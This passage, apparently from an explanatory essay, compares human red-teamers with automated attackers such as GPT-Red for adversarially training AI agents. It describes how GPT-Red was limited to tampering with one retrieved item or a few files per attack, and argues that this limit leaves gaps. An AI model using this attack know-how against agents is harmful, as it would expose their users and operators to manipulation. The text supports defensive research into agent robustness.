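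Performance without attacks improved in the simulation, but the simulation was lenient. In a real browser, where a program checked the submitted form, the agent completed 25.56% of tasks before training and 44.44% after ordinary practice. The researchers did not test the adversarially trained version in the browser. No people took part, and Kimi-K3 did not learn from one episode to the next, whereas a persistent human attacker could.

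### Are people better training partners?

Automated attackers may be starting to outperform people at attacking language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that people consistently do better than automated attackers, especially against defences that change or depend on context. But in *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that, on one set of tests, their automated attacker found working attacks in more scenarios than human red-teamers had. OpenAI trained this attacker alongside a varied group of defending models. The result is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is still far from solved.

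People may be worse training partners than automated attackers, even if they remain better at attacking. Wallace and colleagues point out that collections of attacks, including those from human red-teamers, are so small that a model can learn their particular patterns and stay vulnerable to new attacks. An automated attacker can keep producing new attacks as the agent improves. Participants in Duan and colleagues' study could train a robot in ten minutes because it had to hold only one object and withstand only six pulls.

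People may be more useful for finding attacks that the constraints leave out. GPT-Red could change only one retrieved item or a small group of files per attack, and earned no reward for attacks that broke this rule. The rule keeps training realistic only if designers have correctly guessed what an attacker can reach. The human studies here could not test that guess, because participants were limited to six pulls in one and a single message in the other. A more demanding test would give people a real attacker's access and let them decide where to attack.
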